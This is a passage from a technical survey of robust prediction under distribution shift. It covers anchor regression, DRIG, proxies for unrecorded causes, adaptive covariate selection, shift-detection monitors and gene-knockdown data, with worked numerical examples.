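The anchor objective is the risk expression with γ in place of t², so minimising it minimises the risk at t² = γ. Since the risk never falls as t² grows, the risk at t² = γ is also the worst-case risk over all shifts with t² ≤ γ. The best slope is 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which falls towards the causal coefficient of 1 as γ rises.

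| Predictor | Slope | Risk | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 0 | 2 | 3 + t² | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5 | 7.22 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 + 0.08t² | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.76 | 5.33 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal predictor has lower risk than least squares when |t| exceeds 2, and lower risk than anchor regression with γ = 5 when |t| exceeds about 3.46. In training, A² is always 1, so the risks are those in the column for t = 1. There, the causal predictor's risk is 1.33 higher than that of least squares, while anchor regression's is only 0.43 higher.

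With γ = 5, the theorem covers shifts up to |t| = 2.24, but the predictor remains more accurate than the causal one up to |t| = 3.46. The crossover in this example is always at t² = 2γ + 2, more than twice the t² that the predictor was tuned for. The same pattern holds in the three-variable system, where weights tuned to noise of variance v on X2 are more accurate than the causal predictor up to a variance of 2v + 2.

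In every linear system that obeys the intervention law, the mean square of the shift can be at least twice as large as expected before the best weights for the expected shift do worse than the causal coefficients, provided that the shift has the expected direction. Moving the weights away from the causal coefficients lowers the error by an amount that does not depend on the shift and raises it by an amount that does. At the best weights for a given shift, the increase is exactly half the decrease. Doubling the mean square of the shift at most doubles the increase, so the increase still does not exceed the decrease.

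A larger mistake can make anchor regression worse than the causal predictor. At t = 10, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a risk of about 12, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* shows more generally that a worst-case optimal predictor never has a higher worst-case risk than the causal function if the real interventions belong to the assumed set, but it can if they fall outside that set.

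### Measurement noise needs a different remedy

If the test data may contain independent measurement noise with variance up to γ on each covariate, the worst-case risk is the training risk plus γ times the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression with penalty γ minimises this quantity. If some covariates may be measured with more noise than others, the penalty on each squared weight should be the largest plausible noise variance for that covariate.

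Ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, whereas anchor regression in the example above pulls them towards the causal coefficients. In the three-variable system, the best weights for measurement noise of variance 4 on both covariates are about 0.15 on X1 and 0.26 on X2. X2, the effect, gets more weight than X1, the cause, because it varies more and the same noise obscures it less. If the noise affects only X2, the best weights are 0.83 on X1 and 0.17 on X2.

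| Predictor (weights on X1 and X2) | Measurement noise on both | Noise on X2 only | Intervention noise on X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ridge (0.15, 0.26) | 1.32 | 1.24 | 2.34 |
| Tuned to noise on X2 (0.83, 0.17) | 3.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

All the noise in the table has variance 4. The ridge weights do best against the noise they were tuned for and worst against intervention noise on X1. When someone raises X1 by 1, Y and X2 also rise by 1, but the ridge prediction rises by only 0.41. The weights tuned to noise on X2 are instead vulnerable to measurement noise on X1, because they depend heavily on an accurate reading of it. The choice of penalty therefore depends on whether the instruments will get worse or the quantities themselves will change.

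### Shifts in the variance

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on differences in averages between training environments. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals and X2 is noisier in one of them, but every variable has a mean of zero in both. Any linear predictor then has an average error of zero in each hospital, so the penalty is zero and the method gives the same answer as least squares for every γ.

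Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use differences in risk instead. Their method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), minimises

(risk in a reference environment) + γ × (average excess risk over the environments).

An environment's excess risk is its risk minus that of the reference environment, which must be the least disturbed one. DRIG is least squares on the reference environment alone when γ = 0 and on all the data when γ = 1.

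If the noisier hospital adds variance 2 to X2 and both hospitals count equally, the penalty in the three-variable system is γ times the squared weight on X2. DRIG with γ = 4 then gives the weights 0.83 and 0.17 from the table. DRIG uses the difference between the two hospitals to identify X2 as the vulnerable covariate, and γ sets how much more noise it guards against.

The theorem behind DRIG assumes a linear system whose equations have the same coefficients in every environment. It describes the test noise by its second-moment matrix, which combines means and variances. DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all noise whose matrix is no larger than that of the reference environment plus γ times the average increase seen in training. When the environments differ only in their means, and the anchor is zero in the reference environment, DRIG and anchor regression are the same. Otherwise DRIG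 can protect against more shifts. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG protects against shifts in every direction if every variable varies more in the second environment.

In one of their examples, X is pure noise and Y = 2X + noise, where the two noise terms have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A second environment adds an intervention to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. With γ = 5, the formulas show that anchor regression protects against interventions with a mean square of up to 1.125, and DRIG up to 3.125. The causal predictor becomes more accurate than least squares on the pooled data when the mean square of the test intervention exceeds 2.25. The threshold is 3.25 for anchor regression and 7.25 for DRIG.

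No theorem determines what γ should be. Shen and colleagues recommend calibrating it with data from the test environment, even if those data lack outcomes, and relying on knowledge of the field if no such data are available.

### Guarantees without a causal model

Berarducci and colleagues drop the requirement for a linear system and a reference environment. Their version of causal regularization needs only two training environments with finite second moments. It uses the absolute difference between the covariates' second moments in the two environments along each direction, so it does not matter which environment is noisier. The penalty is the squared distance of the weights from the stationary point of the risk difference, with more emphasis on the directions where the environments differ most.

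The average training risk plus γ/2 times this penalty then equals the worst-case risk over a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution whose second moments stay below a bound, which starts at the training average and expands with γ in the directions of the observed differences. The method works even when the environments share no mechanism. In one example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2 in one environment, while in the other X1 and X2 both cause Y through a nonlinear equation.

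The result is so general because second moments alone define the set. A causal model can give reasons to expect that a new environment will belong to the set. For example, if two hospitals differ only in the precision of one instrument, a third hospital with a worse instrument of the same type should differ from them in the same direction. Without such reasons, it's hard to know whether the theorem applies to a new environment.

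### Shifts in the outcome or in a hidden variable

The causal predictor protects against interventions on the covariates. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* gives an example where the outcome shifts too, and the stable weights are about (0.44, −0.92) instead of the causal (1, 0). In this example, Y = X1 + H + noise and X2 = −Y + noise, where the hidden variable H also affects X1. The second environment adds a shift with mean 3 and variance 4 to Y, along with smaller shifts to X1 and X2.

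X1 does not reflect the shift in Y, so the causal predictor's risk rises from 2 to 15. X2 contains the whole shift with its sign reversed, so it gets a weight close to −1. If the three shifts are independent, the risk of the stable weights is about 1.1 in the first environment and 2.3 in the second, lower than the causal predictor's in both.

Hidden variables cause similar trouble. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a shift in a hidden confounder, where the causal coefficient has a higher risk than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Their earlier example behaves this way if the anchor moves H instead of X:

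- H = A + noise
- X = H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

If a shift t replaces A, the causal predictor's risk is 5 + 4t². Least squares now has a slope of 2.33 and a risk of 3.22 + 0.44t². Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a slope of 2.71 and a risk of 4.02 + 0.08t². As γ grows, the slope moves away from the causal coefficient of 1 and towards 3, because a unit rise in H raises X by 1 and Y by 3. A slope of 3 makes full use of the confounding and gives the most stable predictor here.

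Anchor regression finds this slope only because H shifted during training. If the anchor had moved X in training and H shifted afterwards, the slope for γ = 5 would be 1.29 and the risk 4.02 + 2.94t². Anchor regression would then be protecting against the wrong kind of shift, and would do worse than least squares, whose risk is 3.22 + 1.78t².

An intervention can also change the coefficients in the outcome's equation. Du and Xiang (2022) note in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* that the causal function can then differ arbitrarily between environments, and look for something else that stays the same. In their example, Y = aX1 + X2 + noise and X3 = Y + X1 + noise, where a varies between environments and both causes and every noise term have variance 1. If a changes from 1 to 3, the old causal predictor's risk rises from 1 to 5.

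However, a also affects X3. In the new environment, a regression of X3 on X1 and X2 has a slope of 1 + a on X1, so it identifies a without any outcome data. For every a, the best prediction of Y is half the fitted value from that regression, minus X1, plus half of X3, and its risk is 0.5. The method requires covariate data from the new environment and at least one recorded effect of the outcome, a kind of covariate that a causal predictor leaves out.

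### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, the causal function may be worst-case optimal but impossible to learn. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* treats optimality and learnability separately. If the test inputs stay within the range of the training inputs, a worst-case optimal predictor can be learned when the training data determine the causal function over that range and the interventions either preserve the influence of hidden variables on the covariates or include one that removes it.

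Functions that agree within the training range fit the training data equally well, even if they differ outside it. So if we know only that the causal function is continuous, then for any predictor, some system fits the training data perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the lowest achievable worst-case risk by as much as we like.

Limiting the steepness of the function bounds the error outside the training range. Suppose that neither the true function nor the learned one changes by more than K per unit of input, and that they agree on the training range. At a distance δ outside that range, they can differ by at most 2Kδ. If the interventions also remove the hidden influence, the excess worst-case risk is at most 4K²δ². For K = 1, this bound is 1 at a distance of 0.5 and 100 at a distance of 5. Assuming that the function continues in a straight line outside the training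 range removes the problem entirely, if the assumption is true.

Interventions that depend on a hidden variable can make predictions fail even in a linear system. Suppose an intervention sets X to a multiple of a hidden H. The best slope then depends on the scale of H, but systems with very different scales can produce identical training data. The work proves that any slope other than the causal one can do arbitrarily badly in some of these systems. The causal predictor has the advantage here because the shift is unknown, as well as because of its size.

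### Learning from a single environment

Anchor regression, DRIG and causal regularization all learn from labelled variation in the training data, such as differences between hospitals. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, try to do without such labels. They assume that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The causal function's mean squared error is then the same whether its predictions are low or high, which is not true of many non-causal predictors.

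Their method adds a penalty for variation in the mean squared error across prediction levels. This amounts to creating artificial environments by reweighting the training cases by their predictions, such as keeping only those with predictions below some threshold, and checking whether the risk changes.

In one simulation, Y was 2X1 plus noise, and X2 was 0.5Y plus noise. Least squares had a risk of 2.86 without a shift. Reversing the sign of Y's effect on X2 raised the risk to 9.17, and reversing and doubling the effect raised it to 13.86. With a very strong penalty, the risk was between 4.01 and 4.03 in every case, almost the same as the causal function's risk.

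That simulation deliberately used non-normal noise. If all the variables are jointly normal, the least-squares error is independent of the prediction, so least squares has zero penalty as well as the lowest training risk. In the three-variable system with normal noise, the method would choose (X1 + X2)/2 whatever the penalty's weight. A hidden confounder can cause a similar failure.

A neural network also failed to recover the causal function fully. As the penalty increased, the network's distance from that function fell from 0.70 to 0.41 and then rose to 0.80. With the effect of Y reversed and doubled, the lowest average risk at any penalty was 2.30, compared with 5.01 for standard training and about 1 for the causal function.

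Yang and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for any penalty strength, but it covers only reweightings of the inputs that leave the distribution of the outcome given all the covariates unchanged. Adding noise to an effect of the outcome changes that distribution. Protection against such noise depends on recovering the causal function, which requires the stronger assumptions.

### Robust agents and causal models

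*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines the reverse question of whether an agent that performs well under many shifts must have learned a causal model. The agent makes one decision from some observations and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision does not affect the environment, so prediction is a special case of this setup. The agent also knows which shift has occurred.

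Their theorem concerns local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to one variable regardless of the others, such as setting it to a value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes for no. A mixture, such as adding noise, picks one of several local interventions at random. For almost all decision tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment's distribution, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the payoff.

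The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50%. An experimenter makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella at p = 0.2, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so r is 37.5%. With enough tests like this, the experimenter can work out how the variables affect one another.

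If an agent's expected payoff is always within δ of the best possible, we can recover an approximate causal model from it. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. The paper also shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for all these shifts.

The theorem requires robustness to every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables that the agent never observes. A predictor that tolerates a noisier thermometer meets only a tiny part of this requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. The theorem concerns the information in the agent's policies and doesn't describe how the agent stores it.

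The theorem also does not imply that predictors should use only causes. An agent that understood the three-variable system and knew how noisy X2 had become would use the causal model to calculate how much weight to give X2, rather than ignore it.

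## Theory and simulation: when some causes are not recorded

The guarantees for causal predictors assume that the data include every causal parent of the outcome, and few datasets do. A delivery firm that predicts trip times may record the length of each trip but not the weather. A predictor that uses only the recorded causes is less accurate than one that uses all of them, and it can also lose its stability. If rain adds 20 minutes to a trip, the average 10-mile trip will take longer in a wet month than in a dry one, even though distance and rain affect trip time in the same way in both months.

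The outcome's distribution given only the recorded causes is an average over the missing ones, so it changes when the missing causes become more or less common. If a missing cause takes only a few values, the outcome follows one of a few regressions, one for each value, and these regressions can stay the same even when the average changes. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference*, test whether the regressions are the same in every environment and use the test to search for causes among the recorded variables, but finding those causes does not restore the lost accuracy.

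The wet umbrellas in the firm's lobby could recover some of it, as long as they remain correlated with the rain. Zuo and Wang analyse when a proxy like this is worth using.

### The value of a proxy

In their main example, the outcome has two causes, C1 and C2, and a third variable X depends on both:

- Y = C1 + C2 + U
- X = C1 − C2 + V

C1, C2 and the noise terms U and V are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The data include C2 and X but not C1. X doesn't cause Y, but it is a proxy for C1.

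The causal predictor can use only C2, so its error is C1 + U and its risk is 2. Least squares can do better because X + C2 equals C1 + V, a noisy measurement of the unrecorded cause C1. Since C1 and V have the same variance, the best estimate of C1 is half of that measurement. Least squares therefore predicts C2 + (X + C2)/2, or 1.5C2 + 0.5X, and its risk is 1.5. The weight on C2 is larger than its causal effect of 1 because the extra 0.5 cancels the part of 0.5X that comes from C2.

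The table shows how both risks change if the predictors are fitted on unperturbed data and something then disturbs one variable.

| Change after training | Risk using C2 | Risk using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 shifts by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| Intervention noise of variance v on C1 | 2 + v | 1.5 + v/4 |
| Intervention noise of variance v on C2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance v on X | 2 | 1.5 + v/4 |
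| Measurement noise of variance v on C2 | 2 + v | 1.5 + 2.25v |

A shift in C1 makes the proxy more useful. When C1 rises by 4, Y and X also rise by 4. The causal predictor accounts for none of the change in Y, while the predictor that includes X accounts for half of it and has a risk of 5.5 instead of 18. Reddy and colleagues likewise find that proxies for hidden confounders help when the confounders shift.

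Intervention noise on C2 does not change either predictor's error. Raising C2 by 1 raises Y by 1 and lowers X by 1, so the prediction from both covariates also rises by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Noise on X is different because it contains no information about C1 or Y. It has the same effect as noise on X2 in the three-variable system, and the crossover again comes at an added variance of 2.

The last row is not one of Zuo and Wang's shifts, but it follows from the law for measurement noise. The predictor that includes X puts a larger weight on C2, so it loses more accuracy when C2 is badly measured. It becomes less accurate than the predictor without X at a noise variance of only 0.4, even though the proxy has not changed.

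### The rule for dropping the proxy

For Zuo and Wang's shifts, the comparison has a simple general form. Let b be the fitted weight on X, q the variance of the noise in X after training, and δ the distance between the mean of C1 in the new environment and its mean in training. Dropping X lowers the risk when

bq > (2 − b)(1 + δ²).

With b = 1/2 and δ = 0, this requires q to exceed 3. The noise in X starts with a variance of 1, so the added variance must exceed 2, as in the table. If the mean of C1 has also moved by 1, the added variance must exceed 5.

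q is not observed directly, but it can be calculated from the variances of X and C2. The variance of X is the sum of the variances of C1, C2 and V, so as long as C1 keeps its variance of 1, q is the variance of X minus the variance of C2, minus 1. With b = 1/2 and δ = 0, the rule is to drop X when its variance exceeds that of C2 by more than 4. In the training data, the difference is 2. Noise on X increases the difference, but intervention noise on C2 does not change it, because that noise raises both variances equally.

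The rule is useful in a new environment because it can be checked without outcomes, but it depends on the assumed shifts. Measurement noise on C2 narrows the gap, so the rule would favour keeping X when dropping it may be better.

An approach based on invariance has trouble in this system. If μ is the mean of C1 in an environment, the average of Y is C2 + μ given C2 alone, and (3C2 + X + μ)/2 given both covariates. Both averages change with μ, so a method that accepts only invariant sets of covariates would accept none. If it then predicted a constant, it would do worse than the causal predictor.

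### Learning when to drop it

In most applications nobody knows the equations, so Zuo and Wang propose learning the rule from several training environments. Their algorithm, environment-adaptive covariate selection, has five steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of the covariates, using all the training data together. In the example the subsets are C2, X, both and neither.
2. Summarise the covariates in each training environment, here by the standard deviations of C2 and X and the correlation between them.
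3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Fit a selector that maps the summary of an environment to a subset, choosing the selector with the lowest average error. In the example it is a small decision tree with at most two levels of splits.
5. In a new environment, compute the summary from the unlabelled covariates, and predict with the subset that the selector picks.

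Step 4 uses the size of each error as well as the identity of the best subset. A wrong choice between two nearly equal predictors therefore carries only a small penalty, and the selector gives more weight to environments where the choice affects the error more.

In their simulations, Zuo and Wang shifted the mean of C1, added intervention noise to C2 or added noise to X. The shifts and the standard deviations of the noise ranged from 0 to 4. The reference setting had 20 training environments for each type of shift, with 100 observations per environment. They tested on 60 new environments covering the same range and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

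The average error was 3.38 for the predictor using C2, 2.29 for the one using C2 and X, and 2.11 for the algorithm. According to the risk formulas, always picking the better of the two fixed predictors would give an error of about 2.09, so the algorithm chose between them nearly as well as possible. Its gain over always using X is modest because X is harmful only in environments where it is very noisy.

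The training data in these simulations already included perturbed environments, which lowered the weight on X to about 0.46. These environments also raised the training average of C1 to about 0.67, so both predictors had the wrong intercept wherever C1 kept its usual mean of 0. This added more error to the predictor without X. Together, these effects move the crossover from an added variance of 2 to about 3.9.

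The selector depends on a summary that separates harmful noise from harmless noise. Using only the correlation gave an error of 2.14, almost as good as the full summary. The correlation is −0.58 in the unperturbed system, and noise of variance 4 moves it to −0.85 if it enters through C2 and to −0.38 if it enters through X. Using only the standard deviation of X gave a larger error, 2.21, because both kinds of noise increase it. Using only the standard deviation of C2, which noise on X does not affect, gave an error of 2.36, worse than keeping X everywhere.

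The selector can also choose wrongly when training data are scarce and noisy. With 5 observations per training environment and a standard deviation of 10 for the training noise in Y, its error was 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always keeping X. Requiring C2 in every subset helped under these conditions. Zuo and Wang warn that such a requirement can also do harm, for instance when a recorded cause is correlated with a missing one and its fitted weight partly reflects the missing cause.

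They also prove that, with enough environments and enough observations in each, the selector's average error approaches that of the best selector of its type. The proof doesn't require knowledge of the causal graph, but it assumes that the training and test environments are drawn at random from the same population. Even the best selector may perform poorly, since the summaries may not contain the necessary information.

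### Letting every coefficient vary

A model that adjusted its weight on X to the noise level would never need to drop X, as with X2 in the three-variable system. Zuo and Wang therefore compare their algorithm with a "contextual" predictor, a regression in which every coefficient is a linear function of the environment's summary.

| Setting | Subset selection | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
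| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 4 irrelevant covariates added | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 irrelevant covariates added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| 8 irrelevant covariates added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training perturbations up to 2.4 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| Training perturbations up to 2 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| Training perturbations up to 0.8 | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| No training perturbations | 2.42 | 3.45 |

The contextual predictor is clearly better in the reference setting, which has two covariates and training environments that cover the full range of test shifts. Irrelevant covariates hurt it because it must also learn how each of their coefficients varies. They also enlarge the summary, which includes the standard deviation of every covariate and the partial correlation of every pair. Going from 2 covariates to 10 raises the number of coefficients from 12 to 616, with the same 60 training environments.

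The contextual predictor also has to extrapolate when the test shifts are stronger than the training shifts. A linear function that describes the best weights well for slight noise can be badly wrong for heavy noise. Subset selection can only switch between predictors it has already fitted. Without training perturbations, it can't learn when to drop X, and its error of 2.42 equals that of always keeping X.

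So adjusting the coefficients is the better method when the training environments cover the shifts likely to occur later and there are few covariates. Otherwise, the cruder method of either keeping or dropping each covariate is safer.

### Bike rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang's two applications show the same trade-off in real data. The first uses hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Each of 730 days is an environment, and the covariates are temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The outcome is the square root of the number of rentals, adjusted for holidays and weekends. Zuo and Wang divided the days into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four.

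| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| Subset selection | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Subset selection reduced the error of least squares by about 4%, and the contextual predictor reduced it by 13%. With four covariates and hundreds of training days, the contextual predictor had few coefficients to adapt and little need to extrapolate.

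Invariant causal prediction, the search for invariant covariates that Peters and colleagues introduced, found no invariant subset in any of the five rounds, so it ignored the weather and predicted a constant. Its error is therefore evidence that strictly requiring invariance can leave a method with no covariates to predict from. It does not measure how well a predictor based on the true causes of bike rentals would have done.

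The second application predicts the logarithm of income from about 1.66 million records in the 2018 American Community Survey, with each state and Puerto Rico as an environment. Because the data have 590 covariate columns, Zuo and Wang used a version of their algorithm that multiplies each covariate by a weight between 0 and 1 instead of choosing among subsets. A neural network learned the summary. The errors were 0.6134 for the contextual predictor, 0.6140 for the selection method, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.02 between groups of test states, so adaptation made almost no difference.

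A simpler summary of averages, standard deviations and category shares left the selection method's error at 0.6152 but raised the contextual predictor's to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the selection method and 0.78 for least squares.

### What unlabelled covariates cannot reveal

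No method based only on the covariates can always make the right choice. Suppose noise of variance 4 enters the system through either C1 or X. In both cases, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7, the variance of C2 stays at 1, and their covariance stays at −1. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two environments have the same covariate distribution but require opposite choices.

| Noise of variance 4 on | Variance of X | Risk using C2 | Risk using C2 and X | Better choice |
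|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7 | 6 | 2.5 | Keep X |
| X | 7 | 2 | 2.5 | Drop X |

Extra variation in X makes X more informative about Y if it comes from C1, which also affects Y, but it is irrelevant to Y if it comes from X itself. The same ambiguity arises if the mean of X rises by 4, since either C1 or X could have shifted. Zuo and Wang simulated both pairs of shifts. Within each pair, their selector picked each subset as often under one shift as under the other, so its error fell between those of the fixed predictors. A contextual predictor has the same problem because it also receives only the summary.

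For linear systems, they prove that the means and covariances of the covariates are enough to identify the best subset, provided that shifts that look the same in the covariates also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and on its covariance with the covariates. This condition can fail only when a cause is missing, because an intervention on a recorded covariate shows up in that covariate, while a change in a missing cause is visible only through its proxies.

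The same difficulty arises when estimating a classifier's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that unlabelled test data identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the data and assumptions about the shift together determine the outcome's distribution given the covariates. To put their example in medical terms, suppose that a blood marker averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that half of the training patients are ill. At a new hospital, the readings look like a mixture of 10% from the "ill" distribution and 90% from the "healthy" one. If only the prevalence of illness has changed, 10% of the patients are ill. But if patients with the same reading face the same risk as before, about 28% are ill. A rule that declared everyone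 healthy would have an error rate of 10% in the first case and about 28% in the second, and we can't determine from the readings which case applies.

This limit also applies to monitors meant to detect harmful shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and make predictions for a new table without further training. Their monitor briefly retrains the last part of such a network to reverse its predictions on the new data while staying accurate on some labelled examples. The monitor raises an alarm if this is unusually easy.

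With the better of two networks, the monitor detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the seven datasets where the shift was harmful. But it also raised false alarms at least 98% of the time on a bank-marketing dataset where accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points, a shift that Nguyen and colleagues classed as benign. Other detectors were often worse. On one census-income dataset, 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm practically every time, even though the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a change in the inputs affects accuracy only if it alters how often the model meets cases that it gets wrong, and a monitor without outcome data can't identify those cases. The monitor does not cover shifts in the relation between inputs and outcome.

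### Assumptions that resolve the ambiguity

If we knew that C1 could shift but the noise in X could not, a more variable X would always be a reason to keep X. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*. They suppose that only the distribution of a hidden variable changes between environments, and that everything else, including the proxy, depends on that variable in the same way in every environment.

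For example, suppose that among patients with identical covariates, some have a severe form of a disease, but nobody records which. A quick test is positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the death rate is 50% in severe cases and 10% in mild ones. At a hospital where a quarter of the cases are severe, 35% of patients test positive and 20% die. Where three quarters are severe, 65% test positive and 40% die. A straight line through these two points predicts a death rate of 30% at a third hospital where half of the patients test positive. This is correct because half of that hospital's cases must be severe. The calculation doesn't require knowing the test's accuracy or the share of severe cases. But if the test produced more false positives at the third hospital, the same line would overstate the death rate.

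Tsai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the hidden variable has a finite number of values, the method needs at least that many training environments and at least that many proxy categories, and these must differ enough from one another. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general, although the method still worked well in simulations with two environments.

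The proxy may also fail to distinguish some hidden values, as when the quick test is equally likely to be positive in two forms of the disease. Several predictors can then fit the same data. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, group the hidden values that the proxy can't separate. They prove that one can still recover a single best predictor if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. They must also assume that the groups capture the differences that matter for the outcome, which nobody can test directly.

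*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) offers another way to use an unreliable covariate without new labels. Its method uses the reliable covariates to guess the labels in the new environment, then uses those guesses to relearn how the unreliable covariates relate to the labels. In the experiment with coloured digits, shape gives the right label 75% of the time. If colour matches the label with an unknown probability p, it should match the guess based on shape with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). If colour matches the guess in 30% of the new images, then p is 10%, so the correlation has reversed and predicting the opposite label from colour would be right 90% of the time.

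This calculation requires the reliable and unreliable covariates to be independent given the outcome. The effect X2 in the three-variable system meets this condition because it depends on X1 only through Y, but Zuo and Wang's X violates it because C2 affects X directly.

### Noisy records of the variable that shifts

A proxy can also be useful if it is available only during training. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, consider a hidden variable A whose distribution shifts between environments. In their simplest example, A causes both the covariate and the outcome:

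- X = A + noise
- Y = A + noise

This is Zuo and Wang's system without C2. X doesn't cause Y, so a causal predictor doesn't use X. If both noise terms have variance 1 and the mean square of A is m, the predictor bX has risk (1 − b)²m + b² + 1, which is lowest when b = m/(m + 1).

As in the earlier example of a shifting hidden confounder, the best weight therefore moves away from the causal weight of 0 as the shift grows. It rises from 0.5 at m = 1 to 0.9 at m = 9. At m = 9, the causal predictor has a risk of 10, compared with 3.5 for a weight of 0.5 and 1.9 for a weight of 0.9.

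Anchor regression can find such weights if A is recorded during training. Oberst and colleagues study the case where the data contain only W, a noisy record of A. For a single hidden variable, using W instead of A lowers the limit on the shift's mean square. The limit is γ times the training value with A, but 1 + (γ − 1)ρ times that value with W, where ρ is the share of W's variance that comes from A. If half of W's variance is noise and γ is 5, the limit falls from 5 to 3 times the training value.

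A larger γ would make up for the noise if ρ were known, but the data on X, Y and W generally don't determine ρ. In one example, every value of ρ from 0.06 to 1 is consistent with the same data. The noise can also affect covariates unevenly. In one simulation, a hidden variable shifted the causes of Y and another shifted its effects, and the record of the second variable was much noisier. The effects therefore looked more stable than they were, and the method gave them too much weight.

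Oberst and colleagues prove that a second record restores the full guarantee if its errors are independent of those in the first and both records respond to every direction in which A can vary. Any covariance between the two records must then come from A, so it can be used to separate the signal from the noise. Oberst and colleagues also show how to tailor the predictor to a particular shift when its mean and variance are known in advance.

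They tested the methods on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth. Temperature served as the record of the shifting variable, and the predictors could not use it as a covariate. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation selected no extra protection, so the methods reduced to ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the average error was 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression with temperature, and 0.525 for a version tailored to the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. The tailored version beat least squares in eight of the nine cases and was worse by 0.001 in the other, but its average improvement was only about 2%.

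## Experiments with real interventions: single cells and a physical test rig

Nobody controlled the weather in the bike-rental and air-pollution data, so researchers had to infer what had shifted between environments. In a laboratory, experimenters can change a chosen variable and record which one they changed. The two main sources of such data in research on robust prediction are human cells in which biologists reduced the activity of individual genes and a small machine built for testing statistical methods.

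### Gene knockdowns as test environments

Perturb-seq uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down a gene in a cell, then measures the activity of many genes in that cell. In 2022, Replogle and colleagues published Perturb-seq data from millions of human cells, targeting every expressed gene. Three prediction studies use their data on RPE1, a line of human retinal cells. Each keeps ten highly expressed genes and predicts the activity of one from the other nine. All cells with the same gene turned down form one environment, so knockdowns absent from the training data can serve as new test environments.

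Shen and colleagues chose the outcome gene because it probably affects none of the other nine genes. Turning it down barely raised the variance of the others, while its own variance was consistently higher in the knockdown environments than in undisturbed cells. If Shen and colleagues are right, no covariate is an effect of the outcome, unlike X2 in the three-variable system. Non-causal correlations would then come from hidden confounders, such as unrecorded genes.

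The test knockdowns mostly target unrecorded genes too. They may shift a hidden confounder or change the outcome without going through any of the nine covariates. The guarantee for causal predictors covers neither case. The three studies compare standard training with methods that give up some training accuracy for more stability. They don't test a causal predictor, because nobody knows the full causal graph of these genes.

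### Two analyses with opposite results

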